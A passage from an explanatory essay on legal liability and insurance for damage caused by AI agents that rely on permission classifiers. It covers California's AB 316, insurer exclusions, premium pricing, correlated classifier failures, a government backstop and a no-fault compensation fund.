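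Under the final act, Nina can use the audit too. If the auditor warned that the classifier sometimes misread forecasts and the provider ignored the warning, the audit is strong evidence against the provider. But even a favourable audit can't show whether the agent asked honestly. If the agent never mentioned that the water was still on, the company gains little by citing the classifier's good record.

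The company might instead argue that its agent decided on its own to turn off the heating. AB 316, a 2025 California law, bars that defence for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no case where such a defence had succeeded, though it cited Air Canada's attempt to blame its chatbot.

TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce feared that the law would also exclude legitimate evidence about causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault. The committee replied that defendants could still present such evidence, and that plaintiffs still had to prove every part of their claim. The management company could therefore argue that the pipe was already cracked and would have burst anyway, though it would struggle to argue that a January freeze near Lake Tahoe was unforeseeable.

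It could also blame others. Suppose the court assigns 60 per cent of the fault to the provider, 30 per cent to the management company and 10 per cent to the building's owner, who left the pipe uninsulated. Their final shares of Nina's loss would be $2,400, $1,200 and $400.

AB 316 bars the company from arguing that the AI did it, but the company can still argue that it took reasonable care by choosing an audited classifier and giving it the facts. Under the two laws, a certificate doesn't automatically defeat Nina's claim either, but she gets nothing if the court finds that both the company and the provider took reasonable care.

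### What insurers exclude and cover

Even if the management company owes Nina money, its insurance may not pay. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes the standard forms that most US commercial insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Form CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury, a category that includes defamation. Form CG 40 48 excludes only personal or advertising injury, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*.

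A company with the narrower exclusion would still be insured for Nina's furniture. With the broader one it probably wouldn't be, because AI Central reads the definition of generative AI as including automated decision-making tools. A classifier that only applied a list of fixed rules might fall outside that definition. The exclusion doesn't reduce what the company owes Nina, but she may be unable to collect if the company has few assets.

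It isn't clear how widely insurers will use these forms. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, called AI exclusions a "backward step" and plans to steer clients away from insurers that impose them, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The same article reports an estimate by Aon, another broker, that more than 90 per cent of insured AI risk falls under policies that neither mention nor exclude it. Insurers and their customers may not find out what those policies cover until they dispute a claim.

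Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. That would pay for 12,500 losses the size of Nina's, but specialist insurers estimate that the largest AI companies could face liabilities of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

From 1 January 2027, Cowbell plans to offer a policy for small and medium-sized US businesses that use AI agents. According to the National Law Review, it covers a firm's own losses and claims by others, including for property damage. The policy's triggers include an agent exceeding its authority, acting without required approval, exposing data, or producing inaccurate or unsafe output (Bacudo, 2026, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*).

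A false permission doesn't clearly meet any of these triggers. The first two don't apply because the management company's agent had approval and stayed within it. The company would have to argue that the classifier's answer was an inaccurate output, and Cowbell might reply that the classifier belonged to someone else. A firm that relies on a permission check should settle this before it buys the policy, because a false permission could leave it uninsured for a mistake that would have been covered without the check.

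Buyers also need to check the limits. Infosecurity Magazine warns that a set of policies that covers $5 million in total may pay only $500,000 on an AI claim.

### Whether premiums reward accurate classifiers

Insurance could make operators choose better classifiers if a bad one made their premiums much higher. In the worked example, false permissions do $400,000 of harm a year under the lenient threshold, $100,000 under the middle one and $20,000 under the strict one. If an insurer covered all of this harm and added 30 per cent for its costs and profit, operators would pay $520,000 a year in premiums under the lenient threshold and $130,000 under the middle one. The lenient threshold earns them only $45,500 more before premiums, so they would prefer a provider that uses the middle one.

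Operators would also have a reason not to go as far as the strict threshold, because it would save them another $104,000 in premiums but cost them $239,500 in wrongful refusals. Insurers don't pay for wrongful refusals, so they would favour the strict threshold if they could make it a condition of cover. It is therefore better for insurers to set a price for each classifier and let operators choose.

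To set that price, the insurer has to know how often each classifier is wrong. One way to find out is to test it before offering cover. The lenient threshold permits 20 per cent of harmful requests and the middle one 5 per cent, so 100 harmful test requests would produce about 20 false permissions at the lenient threshold and 5 at the middle one. Smaller differences take much more testing. To tell a classifier that permits 5 per cent of harmful requests from one that permits 3 per cent, the insurer might need to test each with 2,000 harmful requests, which would produce about 100 false permissions from the first and 60 from the second.

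The other way is to look at past claims. An insurer can learn little from one operator's clean record, because false permissions are rare, but it can combine claims from every operator that uses the same classifier.

Past claims understate the harm if most victims never make one. If only one victim in ten did, the difference in premiums between the lenient and middle thresholds would shrink to $39,000. Operators would then prefer the lenient threshold, because it earns them $45,500 more. Testing partly avoids this problem because it reveals errors that nobody has sued over, but a competitive insurer will still charge only for the claims it expects to pay.

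Some insurers already test AI models. Armilla, a specialist insurer, looks for weaknesses in a model and assesses the customer's risk management before offering cover, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). Fortune (2025) reported that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) plans to have auditors try to make agents leak data or act dangerously, and to charge less to insure safer agents. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that firms will adopt better safeguards to get lower premiums.

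These accounts give reasonable grounds to think insurance could improve classifiers, but they describe only plans and expectations, and some come from companies that sell the insurance. A better test would compare how often classifiers wrongly permitted actions before and after insurers started charging for those errors. The British refund rule offers some indirect support, since the banks with the most fraud cut it sharply once they had to pay for it. But those banks paid the cost themselves, while an insured operator with a low deductible would pay much less of it.

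Insurance could also discourage honesty. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that an insurer might deny cover to a company's executives over a safety problem reported inside the company, according to Hindustan Times. He saw this as a way to strengthen a voluntary safety agreement. But executives who could lose their insurance over a report have a reason to discourage reports, just as an operator may avoid a permission check if a refusal could raise its premium. Insurers should penalise firms for ignoring a warning but not for asking for one.

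### One wrong answer given to 10,000 agents

Insurance works best when losses happen independently. Suppose 10,000 agents each send one request a year, and each request has a 1 in 400 chance of leading to a false permission that costs a stranger $4,000. The insurer expects 25 claims a year, totalling $100,000. If the errors are independent, claims will exceed 40, or $160,000, in only about one year in 500. With the 30 per cent addition, the insurer can charge each operator $13 and keep a modest reserve.

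Suppose all 10,000 operators manage flats in cold places and use the same classifier. An update makes the classifier read 20 degrees Fahrenheit, well below freezing, as 20 degrees Celsius, a warm day. Every agent asks about the heating on the same night and gets the same wrong answer. If each error costs one stranger $4,000, the total loss is $40 million.

If such a mistake has a 1 in 400 chance of happening in any year, the expected loss is still $100,000 a year. An insurer that set its price only by the average loss would charge the same $13, but it would need more than 300 years of premiums to cover the losses from that one night. Insurers therefore have to hold far more capital, charge more, or refuse to cover this kind of event.

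AI Central reports that Kevin Kalinich of Aon thinks insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from a single company. The frozen pipes would cost a tenth of that. But if a million agents received the same wrong answer, the losses would total $4 billion, spread over a million claims. Kalinich worries most about a failure in a widely used model that affects thousands of businesses at once. Insurance Journal's *Emerging Risks to Watch* (2026) raises a similar concern about the few companies that dominate office software.

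Some insurers respond by excluding events in which one AI failure affects many customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine. This keeps the insurer solvent but leaves the management company without cover when a failure affects thousands of people like Nina at once.

Insurers could reduce the danger by spreading their customers across several classifiers. If the 10,000 agents used five classifiers equally, a mistake in one of them would cost $8 million. Such mistakes might happen more often, because any of the five could fail, but each would be easier to pay for. This helps only if the classifiers fail independently, and five products built on the same underlying model might fail together.

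The loss also depends on how quickly the provider corrects the error. If the agents had asked over ten days, 1,000 a day, and the provider had corrected the classifier after the first day, the loss would have been $4 million. A shared classifier spreads an error widely, but the provider can also fix it for everyone at once. Insurers could require providers to report the first few claims immediately and to be able to suspend a faulty verdict.

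### A public backstop

Some industry officials have called for a US government backstop, which would pay part of the losses that private insurers can't cover. An AIUC report that Kalinich co-wrote compares AI with terrorism. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* explains that after the September 2001 attacks caused more than $40 billion in insured losses, insurers restricted terrorism cover until governments stepped in.

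The report describes a hypothetical AI event that causes about $100 billion in direct losses. Deloitte expects AI insurance premiums worldwide to reach up to $4.8 billion a year by 2032, according to Newsmax. At $4.8 billion a year, it would take about 21 years of premiums to cover those losses.

A government backstop could leave ordinary claims to insurers. If insurers paid the first $10 million of any event and the government paid 80 per cent of the rest, the frozen pipes would cost insurers $16 million and the government $24 million. Insurers would pay the full cost of twenty-five independent claims totalling $100,000.

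A small management company couldn't pay for a disaster, and its victims would need the money however rich the largest AI developers are. Those developers could pay many claims themselves, and some would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it, so taxpayers could be subsidising companies that can afford their own mistakes. To avoid that, the government could recover its share later through a charge on AI companies, which would make the public money a loan.

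A backstop might also make insurers careless. An insurer that bears only a fifth of the loss above $10 million has less reason to worry when all its customers use the same classifier. This objection is harder to answer because heavy reliance on one classifier makes the large loss possible. The government could require testing and limit how much of an insurer's business depends on one underlying model, but officials would then have to control much of the risk that insurers were supposed to control through premiums.

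It may also be too early for a permanent scheme, because private insurers may still expand their cover. Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's insurance brokerage, thinks there is too little cover for AI risks but that this is changing. A backstop that expired after a few years would give private insurers time to expand.

### A no-fault fund

A backstop helps insurers pay valid claims, but Nina would still have to prove that someone was careless. A no-fault fund would pay her once she showed that the agent's action had caused the damage. In the worked example, a levy of $10 on each of the 10,000 requests would cover the fund's payouts at the middle threshold, but not its running costs.

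The fund's levy wouldn't cover a correlated error. Repaying an interest-free government loan of $40 million over ten years would add $400 to the levy on each request, four times what each action is worth. Spread over 10 million requests a year, the same repayment would add 40 cents. A land registry can survive one expensive forgery because it collects fees from the whole country, and a fund for AI agents would likewise have to include many more operators than the users of one classifier.

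A flat levy doesn't reward accuracy, so the fund could charge more for classifiers that do badly in tests. It could also guard against false claims by requiring Nina to show a record of the agent's action as well as a wet sofa. The management company would then have to keep that record and give it to her.

Operators could avoid a levy on permission requests by never making any, so it would be better to charge for every agent in use and give a discount to operators that use an accurate classifier. Operators would then pay less if they asked for permission, but the state would need a register of agents to collect the money.
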